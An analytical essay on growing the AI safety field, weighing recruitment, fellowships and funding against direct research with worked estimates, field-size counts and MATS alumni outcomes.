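# Growing the AI safety field: which leveraged strategies work and which backfire

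## What is a leveraged strategy, and how much does the field already invest in them?

AI safety is research, policy and other work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These harms include people using AI to build weapons and AI systems acting against the wishes of everyone in charge of them. Much of the technical research deals with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Capabilities work, by contrast, increases what AI systems can do. Much of it happens at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

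People who want to reduce the risks from AI can do direct work, meaning safety research, policy or engineering. Or they can try a leveraged strategy, which means working to bring more people, money, influence or machine labour to the problem, in the hope of achieving more than the same effort would through direct work. One common form is capacity-building, also called field-building, which covers courses, fellowships, groups, events and media that bring people into the field and prepare them to work in it.

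Suppose a volunteer who will pick up litter on a beach this afternoon has the morning free. If she picks up litter then too, she fills five more bags. If she phones her neighbours instead, and four of them come and fill five bags each, her calls produced twenty bags only if none of the four would have come otherwise. If all four were already planning to come, the calls produced nothing, and she would have done more by picking up litter. The counterfactual is what would have happened without an intervention, and many arguments about leverage are disagreements over someone's guess at it.

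The plan can go wrong in three ways. It fails if nobody picks up the phone. It works but wastes her time if one neighbour turns up for half an hour and fills a single bag, since she could have filled five herself. In both cases, the beach is no dirtier than if she had done nothing. The plan backfires if the neighbours bring a barbecue and leave more rubbish than they collect. In general, an intervention backfires when its goal ends up further away than if nobody had tried it.

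Let N be how clean the beach ends up if she stays in bed all morning, D how clean if she does direct work, and L how clean if she makes the calls. Leverage is worthwhile when L > D. It is a waste when N ≤ L < D, and fails outright when L is about equal to N. It backfires only when L < N. People who dislike a programme often go from saying that the money would have done more elsewhere to saying that the programme did harm, but those claims need different evidence.

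A course on AI risk fails if nobody finishes it. It wastes its budget if every graduate was already on the way to a safety job. It backfires if it convinces able people that AI will be enormously powerful, and they go on to build it faster than anyone would have without them.

Direct work can backfire too, and leveraged strategies multiply its harm as well as its benefit. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human.) If he is right about some line of research, recruiting ten people to do it does roughly ten times as much harm as doing it yourself.

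This is also why people can agree on every fact about a programme and still disagree about whether it backfired. For example, if a graduate joins the safety team of a frontier AI company, people who think such teams make AI safer will count that as a success, while people who think the teams mostly help the company ship better products will count it as a loss.

### The exchange on LessWrong

Arguments about leverage go back to the field's early years, but *Why is LW not about winning?*, a short post from 2025, made the case for more of it unusually bluntly. In it, a pseudonymous writer called azergante asked why members of LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, worked on alignment so inefficiently when the forum's founding essays had described rationality as systematic winning. Azergante argued that a person could spend three or more years on a PhD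 and become one more researcher, or could get ten other people to work on the problem and multiply the result by ten. As an extreme case, azergante compared Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, with Elon Musk, and suggested that Musk had the greater capacity to solve alignment because he could hire many alignment researchers.

The tenfold figure assumes that the ten people can be found, that they would not have come anyway and that they are as good as the person who recruited them. Most of the replies focused on other points. Raemon answered that the community had already tried this a great deal, from the early summer fellowships of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to today's training programmes. Raemon added that some of it had done real harm, since getting Musk involved in 2014 had helped to bring about OpenAI, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the backer who later looked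 most successful, turned out to have destroyed $8 billion. Another commenter said that everyone agrees some effort should go into leverage, and that the question is whether its present share of the total is too high or too low.

azergante was not quite satisfied, and had a point. If people had tried all this, where were the write-ups? On azergante's own LessWrong front page there were about three and a half posts on alignment, as many on AI in general, and none on leveraged ways of approaching the problem. One person's feed on one day is thin evidence. Raemon also had a decent explanation for it: the people who build organisations are busy building them, they talk in places that outsiders do not see, and if recruitment works then most of what one sees afterwards should be research by the recruits. Fair enough, but that explains why the discussion is hard to find. It doesn't give a newcomer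 any way to learn which attempts worked.

Then azergante restated the objection more usefully, suggesting that the field may not know how to put more resources into alignment without sometimes causing very bad side effects. If so, azergante argued, people should surely be working hard to find leveraged strategies that won't backfire, and it is odd that so few write about it.

### How many people work on AI safety?

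We need a rough idea of the field's total effort before asking what share should go into leverage. Stephen McAleese counted about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and about 1,100 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several people. He divides both totals into technical research and non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy.

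| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two counts | Yearly growth in his fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | not given |

The fourth column gives the constant annual growth rate that would produce the change over three years. The total grew by a factor of 2.75, and the cube root of 2.75 is 1.40, so its rate is 40% a year. The last column comes from curves that McAleese fitted to his data for 2010 to 2025. The two columns don't match. If the field had grown from his 2022 figures at his fitted rates, it would have reached only about 750 FTEs by 2025.

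Part of the gap arises because the fitted rates cover fifteen years, and technical growth was slow for the first ten. On the non-technical side, McAleese saw growth accelerate around 2023. He fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, which adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger and "about 30%" can only be an average.

The other part is that he made two separate lists, and the second is more thorough, including people who were already in the field in 2022 but whom the first list missed. The new series has more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, where the old one had fewer than 50. In his 2025 table of non-technical organisations, nearly 300 of the 489 FTEs are at organisations founded in 2022 or before, though he had counted only 100 non-technical FTEs at the time. Some of those organisations surely hired in between,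 but probably not enough to triple. Running the fitted growth rates backwards from 2025 gives around 570 FTEs in 2022 instead of 400, which would lower the growth since then to about 25% a year.

But growth could also have been faster, because the 2022 count included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees under "Other", a group missing from the 2025 count. Without those 80, the total rises from 320 to 1,100, or about 51% a year. So the field probably grew by between a quarter and a half each year, and the lists aren't reliable enough to support a more exact figure.

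Most of the looseness in the estimate comes from McAleese's method. He looked for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then went through their websites by hand and estimated the staff of each. Where only some of an organisation's people worked on AI safety, he guessed the fraction. The result is a count of people at AI safety organisations, which he uses as a stand-in for the number of people doing the work, as he accepted when a commenter pressed him. It leaves out academics who study the safety of language models in ordinary computer science departments.

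The same commenter, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put that group's technical staff at about 18, not the 10 in the table, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence complained that the table overcounts that centre. It lists 25 FTEs there, but perhaps a quarter of them work on anything specific to the risks of transformative AI. The commenter who raised the undercount expected it to outweigh the overcount, which seems right for technical staff. This is less clear for non-technical staff, because that count includes several institutes with similarly broad research.

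Google Scholar profiles provide evidence of growth that does not depend on the lists of organisations. McAleese found 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" on their profiles in 2022, and more than 300 by 2025. However, anyone can choose the label, and it became more fashionable in those years.

The figures for the companies are especially uncertain. The technical table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These add up to 90, about 15% of the technical total. Many engineers at these companies spend part of their time on safety and are missed by a count of safety teams. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That would mean a few hundred people, a rough estimate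 of a similar order of magnitude.

One more year of growth at McAleese's fitted rates would bring the whole field to nearly 1,400 FTEs in 2026, while growth of 40% would bring it to about 1,540. Both figures are extrapolations and are not reliable.

### What already goes into leverage?

The main kinds of leverage differ in what they try to multiply.

| Kind | What it tries to add | Example |
|---|---|---|
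| Recruiting and training | People | MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with research mentors |
| Convening | Contact between people | Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley, California |
| Funding | Money | Earning to give: taking a well-paid job in order to donate |
| Warning and campaigning | Public and political attention | PauseAI, an advocacy group |
| Working inside AI companies | Influence over what the companies build | Safety teams at frontier AI companies |
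| Automating research | Machine labour | AI systems that carry out safety experiments |

Leveraged strategies and direct work sometimes overlap. A senior researcher who supervises three trainees is doing both, and so is someone who does research on a company's safety team partly to gain a say in its decisions.

A first estimate from McAleese's tables is that a little over a tenth of the field works on leveraged strategies. He classes 79 of the 489 non-technical FTEs as advocacy. Another 48 FTEs, on the technical side, are at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train or host other people. The estimate is too low because both tables omit some of the best-known capacity-building organisations, including BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice.

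The share looks much larger when measured in money. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has three main teams working on AI risk, one of which works only on capacity-building. That team has 11 staff, about a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. Some of the money went to work outside AI safety, because the team covers global catastrophic risks in general, but it now works mostly on AI.

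The $150 million comes to about $136,000 for each person McAleese counted in the field, roughly a salary each, and it covers only one kind of leverage from one funder in one year. By one forecast, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the entire field the year before. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a fellowship lasts months and an FTE is a full-time job. But if one in four fellows stayed on full-time, the field would grow by about half in a year.

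## When does recruiting others beat doing the work yourself?

Growth on that scale is worth funding only if the recruits achieve more than their recruiters would have by doing the work themselves. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that recruiting often achieves more than direct work. Suppose you can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of her life. If she agrees, the problem gets nearly two careers instead of one. Bergal says this multiplier argument depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as able as you are.

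Most of her evidence is about the second premise. It comes from surveys and interviews in which people working on AI risk credit the groups and courses that brought them in. On the first premise, she admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Her intuition is that many of the people the larger safety organisations are now hiring, including those joining Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help build a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way.

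Bergal put this to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of the organisations that would lose hires. He didn't know how many of them could do it, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, also thinks the field does too little capacity-building, though he puts more emphasis on researchers spending more of their own time on it. Bergal's team funds this kind of work and she chose whom to quote, so their views are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

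Both premises fit into one formula, with everything measured in years of the recruiter's own work:

gain = people recruited × share who would not have come anyway × quality relative to the recruiter × working years left − harm done

The harm includes whatever good the recruits would have done in the careers they left. A commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety, and some people surely shouldn't switch.

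Suppose a researcher takes a year off to run a course, and ten of its graduates go into safety work. Three of them would not have done so otherwise, and each of those three is half as good as she is and will do six useful years of work. Suppose also that the course does harm equal to losing one year of her research. The course then yields 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 8 years of research at her level, in exchange for the one year she gave up.

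If the share of graduates who would not have come anyway is 5% instead of 30%, and the other inputs stay the same, the gain falls to 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 0.5. The course hasn't backfired, but she would have achieved more by doing the work herself. The two options are equal when the share is about 7%. Few organisers know this share well enough to tell whether theirs is above or below 7%.

The first premise matters just as much, because whether running the course is a good use of a year depends on how productive the person running it is. If someone ten times as productive ran the same course with the same graduates, the graduates' quality relative to hers would be 0.05, and the harm would be a tenth of a year of her work. The gain would be 0.8 years, less than the year she spent.

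### Growth and deadlines

The boldest version of the argument relies on recruits being able to recruit others. In 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration*, Matt Wage supposed that you could spend two years finding one person at least as good as you at improving the world, who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. If you then stopped, the world would be at least as well off as if you had done nothing for those two years and worked for the rest of your life. This holds even if you would have recruited ten people in those later years, because your recruit is by assumption at least as good as you and so will do something at least as good. Wage concluded that the next two years of your life may plausibly be worth more than all the later ones.

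Tomasik's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* illustrates the problem with this reasoning. If a movement grows by 50% a year and early work is worth proportionally more, a year of work in 1975 was worth about 190,000 years of work in 2005. Hardly anyone would accept that about their parents' generation. He argues that the reasoning fails because movements run out of people to recruit. In his example, a quantity grows through 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then stays at 50 for fifteen more periods, for a total of 884. Starting one step further along doubles the initial quantity but raises the total only to 933, a gain of 5.5%.

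Ryan Carey reported the same levelling-off from experience. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, he estimated that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence, grew by over 50% a year around 2010 and by around 10% a year by 2018 to 2020. Individual recruiters slow down too. Carey found his best friends easy to recruit, his other friends harder, and their friends harder still. He thinks some students should recruit for a month and others for a year, then work on becoming good at something.

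There is still a case for growing early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, worked out what a recruit is worth if the movement will reach a fixed size anyway and recruiting only gets it there sooner:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

Tomasik's series fits this, since (50 − 1) × 1 is 49, the difference between his two totals. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people gains ten a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring the movement's growth forward by a day, which adds 90,000 days of work, or about 25 years for each recruit. If the movement will level off at 20,000, each recruit adds only about two and a half years.

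That assumes members cause the growth. Cotton-Barratt notes that if outside events cause it, one more member today may change the later size very little. Outside events probably cause a good deal of AI safety's growth, since many people arrive because AI is in the news.

He also showed how growth can do harm. Suppose a movement of 10,000 is heading for a million, and a controversial stunt brings in 300 people but puts off 1% of potential members. That loss is only 100 people at the movement's current size, fewer than the 300 gained, but 10,000 at full size. Those 10,000 would have done about 200,000 years of work in the twenty years after the movement levels off, while the 300 recruits would add about 80,000 by bringing the movement's growth forward by a month.

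All these calculations assume that the benefits have decades to accumulate. The table instead shows how many years of work one recruit adds if the work stops mattering at a deadline. The last two columns assume that the recruit brings in others, who do the same, so the group grows by 10% or 30% a year with no limit on how many people it can find.

| Years until the deadline | Recruit who never recruits | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
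|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 15.9 | 42.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 57.3 | 630 |

Tomasik was suspicious of figures like the one at the bottom right. With two years left, compounding hardly matters, but delay greatly reduces the gain. If the recruit spends the first year training, the 2.3 years fall to one. With five years left, the same delay cuts 9.0 years to 6.2.

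One commenter on Bergal's post said that in many cases people go from first interest to useful work in under a year, even some university students. Another, who expected AI to outclass top human experts in 2028, guessed that perhaps half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers, but thought this applied much less to policy and communications.

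A near deadline also makes starting early more important, even though each recruit is worth less. If only the first five periods of Tomasik's series count, starting one step further along raises the total from 28 to 51, a gain of 82%, compared with 5.5% over the long run. Tomasik accepts that if artificial general intelligence arrives while a movement is still growing steeply, starting a year or two sooner would have helped quite a lot.

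Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later, while research done decades ahead might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done nearer the danger, when the problem is clearer. He therefore recommended growth first and direct work later, but added that if the danger came early, few people would have worked on it, so each hour of direct work would have been worth more. He was writing when the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040, which left at least 25 years. With only a few years left, his reasoning favours direct work now.

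Ord also liked recruits because they can move to whatever turns out to matter most. In Carey's experience, they mostly don't. They go on believing in the cause they joined for, and complain when the leaders change their minds. A commenter replied with an example in which a year of recruiting produces two years of work on one cause, and you later find a cause ten times as important. If only a quarter of the recruits follow you, they still do six months of work on the better cause, which is worth five times as much as the year you could have spent on the old one. Carey added a note to his post conceding that stubborn recruits don't refute the haste argument as such, though they do make recruiting less valuable than it looked.

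### When mentors or good projects are scarce

The formula multiplies by the number of people recruited, as if the fiftieth were worth as much as the first. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that technical work is mainly short of senior people who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. These findings are impressions from interviews, but MATS Research runs a training programme, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to place juniors.

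Suppose a hundred senior researchers can supervise four juniors each, and five hundred good applicants compete for the four hundred places. Fifty more applicants would add no researchers, though the best of them may displace slightly weaker ones. The field would gain five researchers from hiring one more senior person, who could supervise four more juniors. The technical side of the field looks similar today. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It also lists research managers as especially hard to find, although a good one need not be a great researcher.

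Recruits sometimes create positions for others. By 2023, three MATS alumni had started alignment teams or organisations that took on more people. New funding may also help, and one commenter under Bergal's post expected a lot of it soon from Anthropic's staff and investors. But it takes years to turn a junior researcher into a senior one, and the interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. That would lower the formula's values for both quality and years left.

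In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt wrote that his 2015 paper had left out something important. Bigger movements spend more effort on coordination, and extra work on the same problem brings diminishing returns, so twice the people might produce much less than twice the value. The original paper also made an exception for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). He thought that area had too little credible work for people to join, so doing some was among the best ways to recruit. The shortage is less severe now, but a field still needs good projects before it can use more people.

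### Recruits who end up building AI

Harm is the hardest term to estimate, and people worry most that graduates will go into capabilities work. The best-known reply compares the sizes of the two fields, which a commenter on Bergal's post illustrated with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1 even though half the recruits went into capabilities.

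The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers matters because the safety work has to be finished before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose dangerous AI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, and making it safe takes 12,000 researcher-years of safety work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the danger arrives in 10 years and the solution in 12, which is too late. After the programme, the danger arrives in about 9.5 years and the solution in 8. Doubling both fields instead would have cut the times to 5 and 6 years, and the solution would still have been late.

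In general, let C and S be the numbers of capabilities and safety researchers, and let K and A be the researcher-years of work each group has to do. The danger arrives after K/C years and the solution after A/S years. Safety finishes first when A/S < K/C, which means C/S < K/A. In the example, K/A is about 8.3, so safety finishes first at a ratio of 7:1 but not at 10:1. A programme that adds c people to capabilities and s to safety improves the ratio whenever c/s < C/S. If the field starts at 10:1, a programme can send up to ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety without making the ratio worse.

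People at MATS have guessed at this break-even point. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) judged that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety outweighs five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers work on things that hardly matter, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left. A commenter on Bergal's post, apparently from MATS because they called its alumni "our alumni", put the break-even point closer to one safety recruit per 100 capabilities recruits, but said one per 10 "isn't crazy".

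The race model gives one per 10 from the made-up sizes of the two fields. Getting one per 100 would require either 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, or a typical safety recruit who does far more for safety than a typical capabilities recruit does for capabilities. The commenter gave no calculation. According to the same comment, eight MATS alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities, so the programme would easily pass either test, if the ratio is the right thing to test.

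Often it isn't, because the model leaves out speed. In the example, the programme brought dangerous AI forward by about six months. If a treaty takes nine years and nine months to negotiate however many researchers there are, it would have been ready in time without the programme but is now late. Some research also has to happen in stages, so 1,500 people may not finish much sooner than 1,000. However, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce most other risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. On that argument, delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and tends to raise it if not.

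The model also treats all recruits alike. If the 500 who went into capabilities were on average ten times as productive as the people already there, they would count as 5,000 and the ratio would be back at 10:1. The model also leaves out Nielsen's worry that much alignment work speeds up capabilities. A commenter under Bergal's post raised the same worry about work that makes today's systems behave well without solving the harder problem of far more capable ones. If we count researchers doing that kind of work as capabilities researchers and keep the same made-up figures, the programme still improves the ratio unless fewer than about one in five of its 500 safety recruits work on the harder problem. Some critics of alignment research would guess that the share is lower than that.

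Kidd offers a different defence, that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway. Most have a postgraduate degree in a technical subject or are studying for one, and only a tenth are undergraduates. If he is right, a scholar who goes into capabilities has done no extra harm by attending, and one who chooses safety over a capabilities job adds a person to safety and removes one from capabilities.

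The model's biggest error is that it holds the size of the capabilities field fixed apart from the recruits. One recruit's breakthrough might attract investors, and they might then hire thousands of people who never took a course on AI risk. In the example, 500 extra safety researchers can offset a total of 5,000 extra capabilities researchers, and a single successful company could hire more than 5,000.

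That danger may be smaller than it was, because investors no longer need an AI safety course to learn about AI. Holding back on recruitment also has a downside. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that warned against mass movement building because it might dilute the field, and notes that frontier AI companies grew two to three times larger each year afterward. If the capabilities field doubles while the safety field stays the same size, a 10:1 ratio of capabilities to safety becomes 20:1, even if nobody was recruited by mistake.

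### One very bad outcome

Suppose a programme has 1,001 graduates. A thousand of them each add one good year of safety work, and the other starts a company that sets safety back by 5,000 years of work. The net effect is 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000 years of work, or about −4 per graduate, even though all but one of them helped. If you interviewed 100 graduates at random, you would have a 90% chance of missing the founder and reporting that every graduate had helped.

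It is also hard to judge in advance whether a recruitment programme will do more good than harm. Suppose each participant is expected to add one year of good work but also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 20,000 years. The expected loss is two years per participant, which outweighs the one-year gain. Yet about 90% of such programmes with 1,000 participants would never produce a disaster, so they would have excellent records even though running them was a mistake.

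The AI safety community has candidates for the rare case. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of efforts to get people to think about existential risk, and that if you count them, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far. Another replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including the existence of a community that had worried about AI for years before most people did. Bergal's best guess is that capacity-building has been very positive overall, even after accounting for the harm Sam Bankman-Fried did.

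Successes can be rare and large too. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he founded, definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. A 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining 20,000 years would cancel the loss in the calculation above. So the answer depends mostly on outcomes too rare to show up in a survey of graduates, and a recruiter has to guess at them from the kind of position a programme puts people in. One commenter thought that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. Their rough test was whether it mainly sends people to places where they gain by building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves, or to places where their job is to help others understand what is going on.

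## Do training programmes produce people who work on safety?

Most of the evidence about what happens to recruits comes from the MATS fellowship, which began in the winter of 2021–22, has more than 600 alumni and regularly publishes figures about them. There is less evidence about student groups and courses, even though far more people credited a student group than MATS when Coefficient Giving asked what had shaped their careers.

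### How a research fellowship works

Applicants to MATS first pick one or more tracks, broad areas such as policy, biosecurity or empirical research. Those who pass the first stage then apply to streams within a track. Each stream has its own research agenda and one or more mentors, so the process resembles applying to PhD supervisors, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Some mentors also ask for interviews, coding tests or writing samples.

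MATS also selects its mentors. According to *MATS mentor selection*, it rated mentor applicants out of ten for winter 2024–25 and set its cut-offs partly based on its target of 80 fellows. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026.

Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, on a research project they develop with their mentor. They meet the mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and resolve whatever is holding them up. Halfway through they hand in a research plan, and at the end they present their results at a symposium.

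Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, during which they work much more independently. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far, and accepts roughly 80% of applicants. According to *Applying to MATS*, about three-quarters of all fellows stay on, and the extension accounts for about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. After the extension, they look for a job, return to a PhD, continue working independently or start an organisation.

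MATS has grown mainly by finding more mentors. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows doubled while the number of mentors grew nearly sevenfold. MATS has also moved to three cohorts a year, as it announced in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, or 5.5%. The analysis is unsigned, but someone inside MATS or close to it probably wrote it, because it uses the programme's own application records and recommends changes for the next round. In summer 2026, a language model screened out the weakest applications and graded the rest. About 600 people then applied to particular streams, and the mentors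 ranked them.

Other fellowships follow a similar pattern with different subjects. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, ran one from January to April 2026 in which each fellow did a supervised governance project (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026).

Frontier AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. OpenAI's runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and offers optional desks at Constellation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). OpenAI gives its fellows no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces.

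### Courses, bootcamps, student groups and retreats

Fellowships usually come late in someone's route into the field. Online courses, such as BlueDot Impact's, introduce the arguments about AI risk to people who may never have encountered them. Bootcamps teach practical skills. ARENA, for example, teaches people to build and study machine-learning systems, and some of them go on to the MATS fellowship. A student group can surround someone with interested friends for years, and a retreat lets newcomers spend a few days with professionals.

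Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes careers that show how these programmes fit together. Max Nadeau found the AI safety community as a student at Harvard and went to a small workshop near San Francisco in 2022. He expected to stay three days but stayed six weeks, because someone he met there offered him a job teaching at a Redwood Research bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, and he now makes grants at Coefficient Giving.

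Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, started out in a group of seven to ten people who met weekly in a Harvard dining hall to talk about existential risk. He then went to a workshop and a bootcamp, and later ran Harvard's AI safety student group. He thinks it mattered a lot that older students kept prompting him to apply for things.

The student group, the workshop and the bootcamp could each count Wu as a success, and all three might be right that he would not have got there without them. But adding up their reports would count him three times. Double counting is common among fellowships too. In a dataset of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS and GovAI, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About 12% had done one before and 11% did one afterwards.

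Student groups are harder to track than fellowships because people come and go. Organisers at Yale checked whether participants in their fellowship stayed involved with the group, but warned that this might miss some of the fellowship's effects. Someone might leave because they were busy with other useful projects or disliked the social atmosphere, or might realise only after graduating that the fellowship had changed their plans.

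### What people say brought them in

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team tried to get round this problem by asking people already in the field how they had got there. It ran similar surveys in 2020 and 2023, each covering a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers.

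One question asked respondents to list the four most important influences on their current career path. The team gave them no options to choose from, and some wrote things like "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. These are some of the answers from the 329 people who took part that year:

| Influence | People who named it | Share |
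|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The low figure for MATS is weak evidence about the programme today, because the answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, when it had barely started. The high figure for student groups is also weak evidence about their role today. More people now come to AI safety without first joining effective altruism, so the groups and conferences that mattered in 2021 may matter less.

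Bergal says the results may favour her team's grantees. The team found respondents ad hoc, some through organisations that do capacity-building, and people who know a funder is asking may remember its grantees more easily. The team tries to correct for this when it uses the data.

A larger problem is that the survey left out everyone the programmes failed to recruit. Eighty-two people named a university group, which would be about 8% of the students reached if the groups had reached 1,000, and 0.4% if they had reached 20,000. The table would look the same in both cases, so it can't show how many students the groups had to work with for each recruit.

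An influence can be important without changing where someone ends up. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks that having friends in Oxford who cared about AI safety may have led her to take it seriously about six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell says a grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster, but that he probably would have found his way into AI governance anyway. A programme that brings someone into the field six months early adds half a year of work, which is worth having but much less than a whole career.

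In other cases the programme may have been decisive. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but decided to spend a year on AI safety internships instead. He had been through a summer programme and a student group and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. Adam Kaufman says he needed an internship at Redwood, which he got through MATS, to get his job there. Bergal picked these people because she thinks they do valuable work, and she says her examples are somewhat cherry-picked, so they show that programmes sometimes change careers but can't be used to estimate how often.

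She also concludes from her team's experience that a programme or event can do a lot of good without being exceptional, while most people who make videos or write about AI risk should expect few viewers or readers. She guesses that meeting others at the same stage makes people treat a career change as a real possibility, when it had seemed rather abstract online.

The survey is at least consistent with this. Seven writers or blogs on the list, including Yudkowsky's, received 106 mentions in total, while the 82 mentions of university groups were presumably spread over many campuses. But the list shows only the more common answers, so we can't use it to compare an ordinary writer with an ordinary student group.

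### What MATS alumni do next

MATS, by contrast, knows who took part, so it can look for the people who didn't go into safety as well as those who did. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% of those who replied were working or interning in alignment or the related field of AI control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

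Of the alumni who replied, 78% worked in alignment, but about 85 others didn't reply. The share among all alumni could therefore have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of those 85 worked in alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. People with good news about their careers are probably more likely to answer, so the true figure may well have been below 78%.

The capabilities figure is even less reliable, since 1.4% of 72 is one person. Two other alumni who worked on capabilities replied too late for MATS to include them. Counting them would raise the share to 4.1% and lower the ratio of alignment to capabilities from 56:1 to about 19:1.

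It is also unclear whether independent research counts as a success, because some people choose it and others do it while they look for a job. Kidd acknowledged in 2023 that critics thought programmes like his were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs for. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that taking one would make any difference.

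*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that, of 36 fellows on the 2024 MATS extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety about five months later, another 22% were doing some related work, and 17% were doing neither. A third of the fellows were independent researchers.

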